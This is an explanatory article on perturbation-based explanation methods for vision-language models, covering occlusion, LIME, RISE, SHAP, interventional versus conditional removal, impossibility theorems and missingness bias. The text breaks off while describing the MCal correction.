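# Perturbation-based explanations of multimodal models: how masked prompts and edited images can mislead

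## How altering an input is used to explain an output

A perturbation-based explanation is an attempt to show why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. An analyst alters parts of the input, runs the model again, and gives the most credit to the parts whose alteration changed the output most. The analyst must be able to run the model but does not need access to its inner workings. Researchers first used this method on models with one kind of input, such as photographs or text, and now apply it to multimodal models, which process more than one kind. Vision-language models (VLMs), for example, take an image and a text and return either more text or a score for how well the two match. The explanation of a VLM's output may be a heatmap over the image, a score for each word of the text, or a claim such as "the text mattered seven times as much as the image".

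### From image and prompt to answer

A VLM processes photographs and sentences in pieces. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and then recomputes every vector using all the others, an operation called self-attention. The resulting vectors are visual tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, and then averages over neighbors to reduce these to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore pools sixteen patches, an area of 56 by 56 pixels. Other models combine fewer patches into each token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network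 that compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token, and the *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of merging on a later Qwen model.

Covering a single image patch with a black square directly changes one-sixteenth of a Gemma token, and it can also change every other token through self-attention. Masking one part of an image therefore also changes how the model represents the rest.

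The prompt goes through a simpler process. A tokenizer cuts it into text tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector for each. A further component, the projector, converts the visual tokens to the same format, so that the two kinds can stand in one sequence. In the design that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes, the image tokens come first and the text tokens follow. The language model reads the sequence and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It adds one token to the sequence, computes the probabilities again, and goes on until the answer is complete, so that the probability of a whole answer $a_1,\dots,a_m$ is a product:

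$$p(a_1,\dots,a_m \mid \text{image},\text{prompt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} p(a_k \mid \text{image},\text{prompt},a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

For a yes-or-no question, the probability that the next token is "yes" is usually enough. Some VLMs generate no text. CLIP, an influential early model, encodes the image and the text separately and returns a score for how well they match. Either the probability or the score can be used in what follows.

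### The recipe

Explanation methods go by dozens of names, but a large family of them does much the same thing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fitted 26 existing methods into one framework. As a procedure it has five steps:

1. Choose the units: pixels, patches, regions, words, or simply "the image" and "the prompt".
2. Remove some of the units, or replace them.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record an output, typically the probability of the original answer.
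4. Repeat with other selections of units.
5. Convert the record into credit, one score for each unit.

Each such change to an input is a perturbation, and the scores are attributions. Masking is a perturbation that hides a unit behind a placeholder. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing unit, so the gap is filled with a baseline, such as black pixels, a blur, another photograph or a dummy word. Deleting a word outright, which closes the gap, also counts as a baseline. The whole set of decisions makes up a perturbation scheme. Covert and his coauthors stress three of them: how to remove a unit, which output to measure and how to summarize the results. They point out that any choice of one can be combined with any choice of the others, and they produced more than sixty new methods this way.

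A tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of attribution tools, applies this method to Google's Gemma 4. Given a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle and a request for a one-sentence description, the model describes a light teal Beetle, a yellow wall and two brown doors. The tutorial divides the photograph into either a grid of twenty rectangles or fourteen segments that a separate model, SAM-2, draws around objects. The software paints over one region at a time with a baseline color, measures how the output changes, and then lays the scores over the photograph as a heatmap. A user can also get a heatmap for the words "Volkswagen Beetle" alone.

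Units can also come from the question. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", the pipeline in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) extracts the word "spoon", uses an object detector to locate one, widens the detected outline by four pixels and blurs the area inside. If no detection has high enough confidence, the pipeline perturbs the whole image instead. This happened in fewer than 3% of cases on two of the test sets but in about 19% on HallusionBench, mostly because of questions about charts. An average over HallusionBench therefore mixes two rather different perturbations, which is clear only from the appendix.

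### Occlusion, LIME, RISE and SHAP

Occlusion is the oldest of the four best-known methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier located the object or relied on its surroundings. They slid a gray square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible. Removing one unit at a time can miss regions that matter. If either of two regions is enough for the answer, covering only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

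LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several units at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide an image into super-pixels, contiguous areas of similar pixels, and turn random selections of them gray; in a text they drop random words. They then fit a linear model $g$ to the original model's outputs $f(z)$ on these altered inputs $z$, minimizing $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$. Here $z'$ lists which units are present, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for alterations closer to the original input $x$. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. To show the method's use, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations.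 The choice of units limits what LIME can express, and Ribeiro and his coauthors note that no set of super-pixels can explain a model that labels an image "retro" because of its sepia tone.

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) dispenses with both the segments and the linear model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image $I$ by many random masks $M$ and define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

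$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda)=1\right]$$

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" uses coarse masks that are smoothly enlarged, because switching single pixels on and off can make the output swing erratically and would require far more samples. When a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, the resulting importance map highlighted the one black sheep. Testing such maps by gradually uncovering an image on a plain background can mislead the classifier, which may report a balloon if the uncovered region is oval. The paper therefore starts that test from a blurred copy of the image, which reduces this problem.

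SHAP borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the players, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the units of the input as players and the model's output as the proceeds. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ units and $v(S)$ the output when only the units in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

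$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The score for unit $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the units. The scores always add up to the difference between the output with every unit present and the output with none. A unit that never changes the output gets zero, and two units with the same effect in every combination get the same score. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one score per unit, only this one satisfies a short list of such conditions. However, their proof takes $v$ as given, and $v$ depends on the baseline.

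Applying the rule exactly takes a lot of computation. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) applies it to VLMs, treating text tokens and image patches as players and replacing hidden words with a mask token and hidden patches with black. It divides most images into sixteen patches, so a ten-token question gives 26 players and about 67 million subsets. *MM-SHAP* samples only $2p+1$ subsets for $p$ players, or 53 in this case. *GLIMPSE* (2025) argues that perturbation methods in general need more runs as image resolution and text length increase, which makes them impractical for long free-form answers.

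These methods can disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap is incomplete unless its assumptions are stated.

### A constructed example

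The Shapley calculation can be done by hand when there are only two players, the image and the text. Suppose someone shows a VLM a photograph and asks, "Is there a tennis racket?" The numbers below are invented.

| Input to the model | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Image and question both masked | 0.50 |
| Question only, image masked | 0.80 |
| Image only, question masked | 0.50 |
| Image and question | 0.90 |

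If the text arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80, a gain of 0.30. If it arrives after the image, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The image adds nothing when it arrives first and 0.10 when it arrives second, so its value is 0.05. Together they make 0.40, the whole distance from 0.50 to 0.90. Occlusion, which subtracts one unit at a time from the complete input, would give the text 0.40 and the image 0.10. The image's credit doubles, though the model and the four measurements are the same. (The two occlusion scores also add up to more than the total change, a sign of an interaction between image and text.)

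The model may have hardly used the photograph and relied instead on a language prior, a regularity in text that lets a model answer without the image. The prior here would be that people who ask about a racket usually have one in front of them. This interpretation depends heavily on the 0.80, which is the model's response to a question about a black rectangle. Replacing the photograph with a blurred image or a different photograph might have given another figure. The 0.50 for the image alone is even harder to interpret, because with the question masked it is unclear what "yes" would be answering.

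### Responses to inputs nobody asked about

Only one of the four numbers, the 0.90, comes from a question someone actually asked the model. The explanation of that answer depends on the other three, which are responses to altered inputs. This is the central difficulty with every perturbation-based explanation, and adding more samples does not remove it, because those are also responses to altered inputs.

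Such inputs are often out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the data on which the model learned its task. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If each classification is explained by replacing the word with a mask token, every explanation depends on how the model classifies the mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The model cannot have learned that classification from the data, so the classification comes largely from the training settings and random initialization.

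Hase and his coauthors acknowledge that, for a single trained model, replacing part of the input undoubtedly caused the output to fall. The measurement is sound, but people can misinterpret it. They expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, while a response to an unfamiliar placeholder may reflect the model's random initialization. Hase and his coauthors propose training the model on masked inputs too, so that they become familiar. Across six text datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much more robust to masking. It also produces a different model, so it is little help in explaining an answer that an existing VLM has already given.

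Their experiments concern text classifiers, and images can look unnatural in more ways than text can. *V-SEAM* (2025) measures the cosine similarity between the features of original and altered images in the vision encoder of LLaVA, an open VLM. Identical features score 1. Images with a masked region scored 0.42, and images in which an editing method had changed only the relevant content scored 0.85. These figures are suggestive at best, because they measure distance from the original photograph rather than from the training data, and an edit that changes less will naturally stay closer to the original. Still, 0.42 indicates a large shift for an operation meant to remove one region and leave the rest alone. Researchers use the term missingness bias when the way something is removed pushes outputs consistently in one direction.

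An explanation that has gone wrong in this way can still look right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. LIME's highlighted snow was a faithful explanation of why the classifier called an animal a wolf, even though snow is a poor reason for that label. Conversely, a heatmap centred on the tennis racket would satisfy almost everyone, even if the model had answered from the wording of the question. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and suggests that this may be the worst combination.

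Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval cannot serve as a test of faithfulness, because people who knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, but they would learn nothing about how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be completely faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and must lose something. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a specific model, task or even neighborhood of similar inputs. A perturbation scheme might then be good enough for questions about spoons but useless for questions about charts.

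## Deciding what the explanation should answer

Someone who asks what drove a VLM's output may want to know whether the output would have been different without a particular part of the input, whether that part alone would have been enough to produce it, how much that part contributed, or how it affected the output through the model's internal steps. These questions can have different answers even for a single photograph and prompt, and a perturbation scheme that suits one question can be useless for another.

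### Necessity, sufficiency and shares of credit

Suppose a VLM receives a photograph, a caption and the question "Is Ana holding a racket?" An analyst removes the photograph, the caption or both, but keeps the question. In the first version, the caption is "Ana raises her racket" and the photograph shows a lone player with a racket, so either is enough for a "yes". In the second, the caption is "Ana is the player in red" and the photograph shows two players, only one of them with a racket, so the model needs both. The probabilities of "yes" below are invented.

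| Parts present | Caption: "Ana raises her racket" | Caption: "Ana is the player in red" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Caption only | 1 | 0 |
| Photograph only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the caption mentions the racket, the caption and the photograph are each sufficient for the model's answer. Removing the caption changes nothing because the photograph still shows the racket, and the reverse is also true, so occlusion gives both parts 0. When the caption only identifies Ana, both parts are necessary, so occlusion gives each of them 1. The Shapley value gives each part 0.5 in both versions, so it doesn't show whether the model could answer from either part alone or needed both.

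Both patterns occur in current VLMs. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models an image and a text, then each input alone, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. On problems about the parity of a mathematical function, where image and text carried the same information, either input alone reproduced the answer in 80.9% of cases. When the models had to name a film's genres from its poster and plot summary, neither input alone reproduced the answer in 38.0% of cases, but according to the models' self-reports, both inputs were needed for only 14.3% of the films.

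*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity exactly. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the parts in a set $S$ keep their values and substitutes replace the rest. Within a tolerance $\epsilon$, the set is sufficient if $|f(x)-f_S(x)| \le \epsilon$. It is necessary if $|f_{\bar S}(x)-f_\emptyset(x)| \le \epsilon$, where $\bar S$ contains all the other parts and $f_\emptyset$ is the output with everything replaced. This definition of necessity is demanding because removing $S$ must return the output to its uninformed level. In the earlier tennis-racket example, masking the photograph lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.80. The photograph had an effect but was not necessary in this sense, since 0.80 is still far from the uninformed 0.50.

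*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) treats both properties as matters of degree. A part's sufficiency for "yes" is the proportion of inputs containing it that produce a "yes", and its necessity is the proportion of "yes" inputs that contain it. If the analyst uses the four rows of the table equally often, the caption about the racket has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 2/3, while the caption that identifies Ana has a sufficiency of 1/2 and a necessity of 1. A different selection of altered inputs would change these figures. The paper also shows that the quantity $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula measures the sufficiency of $S$. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which a part raises the sufficiency of the parts already present, which is a valid quantity but one that few people looking at a heatmap have in mind.

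### Behaviour and internal route

Everything so far concerns how the output depends on the input. How the model computes the output is a separate question, and Javadov and colleagues explicitly make no claim about it. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a clinician's notes. One explanation highlights the lungs, another highlights the word "cough", and both look sensible. The model may have combined the two findings, or it may have relied on "cough" alone because the word often accompanies pneumonia in its training data. An analyst can partly settle this by withholding the X-ray and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. But even if it does, the test doesn't show where in the network the model combined the two findings.

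People often trace this route with attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. In a test on four VLMs in *AIM-CoT* (2025), masking the fifty most attended image regions lowered performance by only 0.73% on one benchmark and 0.55% on another. Those regions were evidently not necessary, though others may have carried the same information.

Components inside a model can also be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, in VLMs that predict directional relations such as "left of". The predictions depended on a limited set of heads, but those heads could not produce them on their own. Sufficiency exceeded one half only when 71 to 100% of all heads were left working.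 Which heads explain a prediction therefore depends on whether the question is about necessity, where the answer is a limited set, or sufficiency, where it is most or all of them.

### Two ways to remove a part

Any test of necessity or sufficiency needs a baseline, and there are two ways to choose it. With interventional removal, the analyst chooses the replacement without regard to the rest of the input. A black patch is one example, and a patch from a randomly chosen photograph is another. With conditional removal, the replacement is whatever the remaining parts make likely. If $x_S$ denotes the parts that stay and $X_{\bar S}$ the random replacements for the others, the two versions of $v$ are

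$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right] \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that takes two inputs and outputs the first, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are always equal. Suppose both are 1.

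| Inputs kept | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when the analyst keeps $x_2$ alone. Interventional removal then flips a new coin for $x_1$, while conditional removal sets $x_1$ to 1, because $x_2$ is 1 and the two always match. Averaging over both orders of arrival gives the interventional Shapley values

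$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)]=0.5 \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)]=0$$

and the conditional ones

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-1)]=0.25 \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12[(1-0.5)+(1-1)]=0.25$$

Conditional removal gives half the credit to an input that the model never reads.

### Odd inputs or realistic ones

Janzing and his coauthors take this result to show that conditional removal is a mistake. They distinguish an object's properties from the numbers fed into a program. Even when the properties are tightly linked, an analyst can choose each number independently. The inputs cause the output, they argue, and we measure a cause's effect by setting it and leaving the others alone. On this view, testing the model on a mismatched pair of coins is legitimate, and its response is real model behavior, as Hase and colleagues accept for masked text.

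The inventors of SHAP defined it with conditional removal, then approximated this with interventional removal to save computation. Janzing and his coauthors think interventional removal is the right definition. They tested both on linear models, taking the correct credit for an input to be its coefficient times its distance from its average, and interventional removal came closer. But the test isn't fully independent of their view, because crediting an input by its coefficient already assumes that only inputs the model reads deserve credit.

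Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue the opposite, that formulas with identical outputs on all realistic data should get identical explanations. In the coin example, a model that computes $x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$ is indistinguishable from the original on every real pair, because the bracket is always zero, so training would never remove the extra term. Yet the interventional Shapley values are now 5.5 and −5, even though the model's output on real data is always 0 or 1. The conditional values are still 0.25 each. The interventional values depend on how the model behaves on inputs it was never trained on, which Frye and his coauthors call a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem."

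They also show how someone could exploit this. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The network's predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The conditional value stayed much the same, since other features still carried information about sex. The zero is roughly the right answer for a programmer who wants to know whether the network still uses the column labelled "sex", but it would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the network's predictions differ by sex.

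In another experiment, Frye and his coauthors built outliers in which the first five of twenty features broke a pattern that the other fifteen followed. They counted an explanation as wrong unless it gave those five the most credit. Interventional explanations of a perfectly accurate detector were wrong a quarter of the time when the data had minimal noise and two-thirds of the time when it had the most. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. But this criterion concerns what made the data unusual, so it favors conditional removal much as the linear test favors interventional removal.

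Shapley values computed on realistic inputs can hide differences between models. Frye and his coauthors prove that, as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional Shapley values converge on an account of how well each feature predicts the label. Two excellent models then get the same explanation even if they use different inputs, which is little help to someone debugging one of them. Conversely, a feature ranking that is faithful to each model's formula can differ between equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally, with a proof checked in the proof language Lean, that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

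### Trouble on both sides

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between interventional and conditional removal a catch-22. Interventional removal forces a model to respond to impossible inputs. For example, if one feature is always the product of two others, replacing it alone creates an input in which it no longer equals their product. Conditional removal requires knowing how every subset of features predicts the rest, so the analyst must build another model, whose errors end up in the explanation.

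Conditional credit also depends on how many units the analyst counts. If someone writes down the coin's result a third time, each conditional value drops from 0.25 to about 0.17, though the model has not changed. The interventional values stay at 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for the copies. Neighboring patches of a photograph often carry much the same information, so a finer grid could reduce each patch's conditional credit in the same way.

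Some of the objections apply to both kinds of removal because they concern how Shapley values share credit. Kumar and her coauthors borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and carry either of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to mention the temperature, which every such beetle needs. Shapley values instead divide the credit equally between the temperature and the mutation if a beetle has only one mutation. If it has both, the temperature gets two-thirds and each mutation gets one-sixth. The temperature is equally necessary in both cases, so its share is a poor guide to its necessity. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further, showing that for some functions, exact Shapley values are zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

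A positive score doesn't show how a further change to the feature would affect the output, either. Kumar and her coauthors consider the model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the single feature gets a score of 2. The output is already at its maximum, so any change to $x$ lowers it, though the positive score might suggest to someone who wants a higher output that $x$ should increase.

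### What the impossibility theorems establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of that failure. Its theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

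The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Completeness then fixes the score as the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline. Take two models that both output 0.7 at $x$, one rising there and the other falling. By adjusting how they behave far from $x$, one can give both an average of 0.4 and hence a score of 0.3. The score cannot reveal which model is rising. Bilodeau and his coauthors prove that, for any behavior near $x$ and any score whatever, some model has both. A user who must decide between two kinds of local behavior from the score alone therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing:

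$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity and sensitivity are here the worst-case rates at which the user correctly recognizes each kind.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around $x$ and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighborhood of interest, as black pixels usually do. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behavior in question with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy.

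Worst cases may not be typical, so Bilodeau and his coauthors also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing. LIME and two methods that measure the model's local sensitivity sometimes did much better on tables, but on images no method was clearly better than chance. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so their results apply less directly to scores for whole regions.

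Much about these methods remains valid despite the theorems. All the usual methods recover the behavior of a linear model, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem does not cover occlusion scores, because they need not add up to any particular total. A Shapley value still correctly measures the average it defines. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with correlated features, and a positive result for methods that give credit to groups of features.

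Above all, a user can put the question to the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as a feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least $\epsilon$ when the feature rises by up to $\delta$. Bilodeau and his coauthors show that a test with $n$ random trials never raises a false alarm and detects a sensitive model with probability at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

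For $L=1$, with a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five trials are enough for 92%. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten pixels require about 20,000.

### Matching the removal to the question

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional removal should depend on the application. Interventional removal suits questions about the model itself, such as whether a word in the prompt has any effect on the answer, because it never gives credit to an input that the model ignores. The analyst should still try more than one replacement, since a large effect may arise because the altered input is unusual. Conditional removal suits questions about information, such as whether a hiring model's outputs reflect an applicant's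 sex through other details in the file.

Necessity is harder to test in a photograph. To find out whether a VLM needed to see a tennis racket, an analyst might cut out that region and fill it with whatever the rest of the picture makes most likely. But if the player is in the middle of a serve, the most likely filling is another racket. The model's answer would stay the same and the racket would seem unnecessary, though the test had shown only that a racket can be predicted from the player's pose. The analyst needs an edit that looks realistic, such as an empty hand, even though the rest of the scene makes an empty hand unlikely.

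To test whether the racket alone is sufficient for a "yes", the analyst pastes it into unrelated scenes. If the new scenes are ones where rackets usually appear, something else in them, such as a tennis court, may cause the "yes". When the question is about a specific change, such as a different caption, the simplest test is to make that change and run the model again, without computing shares of credit. Removing parts of the input cannot show how the model reaches its answer internally, which requires measurements inside the model, such as activation patching.

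## Blanking parts of an image

The simplest form of interventional removal is to paint over part of a photograph in black or gray. An image model has no way to register that the region is missing, so it processes the painted area like any other part of the picture. The painted area can therefore raise the probability of some answers and lower that of others.

### How a black square becomes evidence

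The effect is clearest in convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers before transformers. These networks slide small filters across the image, and many of the early filters respond to edges. Suppose an analyst covers a patch of clear sky above a dog with a black square. The filters barely responded to the sky, but they respond strongly to the square's four straight, high-contrast edges. Later layers combine edges into larger patterns. Several black squares scattered over a grid produce straight lines and right angles at regular intervals, a pattern that appeared in the network's training images mostly in crosswords and mazes. The final layer divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes, none of which is "partly covered photograph", so when the probability of "crossword" rises, the total for "dog" and the other classes falls. Because covering the sky lowered the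 probability of "dog", the explanation method treats the sky as evidence for "dog".

The measured drop therefore has two parts. Let $x$ be the original image, $x_{\text{black}}$ the image with the black square, and $x_{\text{gone}}$ an imaginary input that lacks the region's information and has nothing in its place. Then

$$f(x)-f(x_{\text{black}})=\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{\text{gone}})\bigr]+\bigl[f(x_{\text{gone}})-f(x_{\text{black}})\bigr]$$

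The first bracket is the effect of losing the sky, and the second is the effect of adding a black square. If the three probabilities of "dog" were 0.95, 0.93 and 0.60 (invented numbers), the sky would get a score of 0.35, but only 0.02 of that would come from losing the sky. An analyst can measure only the left-hand side, because a convolutional network cannot process an image with missing pixels.

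The color of the square can be evidence too. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, painted over the main object in photographs and looked at the labels a network then gave. It often took a blacked-out prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a blacked-out bee eater, a brightly colored bird, for a kite or a vulture. (The outline of the painted area can also give the object away, a problem that belongs with the removal of whole objects.)

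A vision transformer turns a blacked-out patch into a token like any other, so blacking out a patch is not the same as removing it.

### Crosswords, mazes and eight colors

The best-known evidence concerns image classifiers, not VLMs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, divided them into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and removed more and more of the squares. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

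When Jain and colleagues blacked out half the squares at random, the ResNet's labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's labels stayed spread almost evenly over the classes. In one example, the ResNet labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black, while the transformer answered "flatworm" or "sea slug". The ResNet's labels changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, and once a quarter of the image was black, its new labels were mostly unrelated to what remained visible. Jain and colleagues found similar results when they filled the squares with the average ImageNet color or random colors, and when they tested several other convolutional networks.

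To test how this affects explanations, they ran LIME on the ResNet with eight baseline colors, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. They then compared the lists of regions that LIME ranked highest for each of the 28 pairs of colors. The lists overlapped little more than random lists would. Switching the baseline from black to yellow would thus give a largely different explanation of the same label from the same network.

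The lists always agree when tokens are deleted because the calculation doesn't use a color, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Removing the regions ranked highest by the transformer's own LIME map changed its label faster than removing regions chosen at random or taken from the ResNet's map, which is a better sign that the transformer's list is right.

Most current VLMs use a vision transformer as their encoder, so the crossword result may not carry over to them. Jain and colleagues also painted black squares on the transformer's input images. The squares did far less damage to the transformer than to the ResNet, but more than deleting tokens did. The improvement in their main comparison therefore comes partly from the type of network and partly from the method of removing patches.

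### Measuring missingness bias

Vision transformers can still make serious errors when parts of an image are blanked. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer trained to find tumors in brain scans. It correctly predicts "tumor" from a complete scan, and also from part of the relevant area alone. But when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumor visible, it predicts "healthy". Masking shifted predictions toward "healthy" across many scans, even when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central patches, where tumors are most likely to be. These scans normally have dark borders, so a baseline can cause errors even when its color is common in the images.

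They measure the drift by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on masked ones:

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}'}\bigl[\text{Class}(f(x'))\bigr]\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\text{Class}(f(x))\bigr]\Bigr)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of complete inputs, and $\mathcal{D}'$ is the set of masked inputs, in which each part is masked with a fixed probability. $\text{Class}(f(x))$ is a list with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. Averaging these lists over a set of inputs gives the share of predictions in each class, which is $p_c$ for complete inputs and $q_c$ for masked ones. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

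Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 complete scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy", and that after masking it labels 20 "tumor" and 80 "healthy". Then

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}=-0.183+0.376=0.193$$

The formula compares only totals, so it can miss errors. If half the answers were "tumor" and half were "healthy", and masking swapped every one, the shares would still be 50% each and the result would be zero.

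The formula can also indicate bias where there is none. Suppose the black patches completely hide the tumor in 30 of the 50 tumor scans. A perfect reader would then call those 30 healthy, for a total of 20 scans with tumors and 80 without, which again gives 0.193. The formula cannot separate the loss of information from the effect of the black patches themselves, and only the second is missingness bias. The test that spared the central patches is therefore more convincing than the number alone. The problem is smaller on ImageNet, since losing information should not make a flatworm look like a crossword.

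### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheap remedy called MCal. It leaves the model untouched and adds one small layer after it. A classifier first produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts these into probabilities. MCal takes the list of logits $z$ and replaces it with

$$R(z)=Wz+b$$

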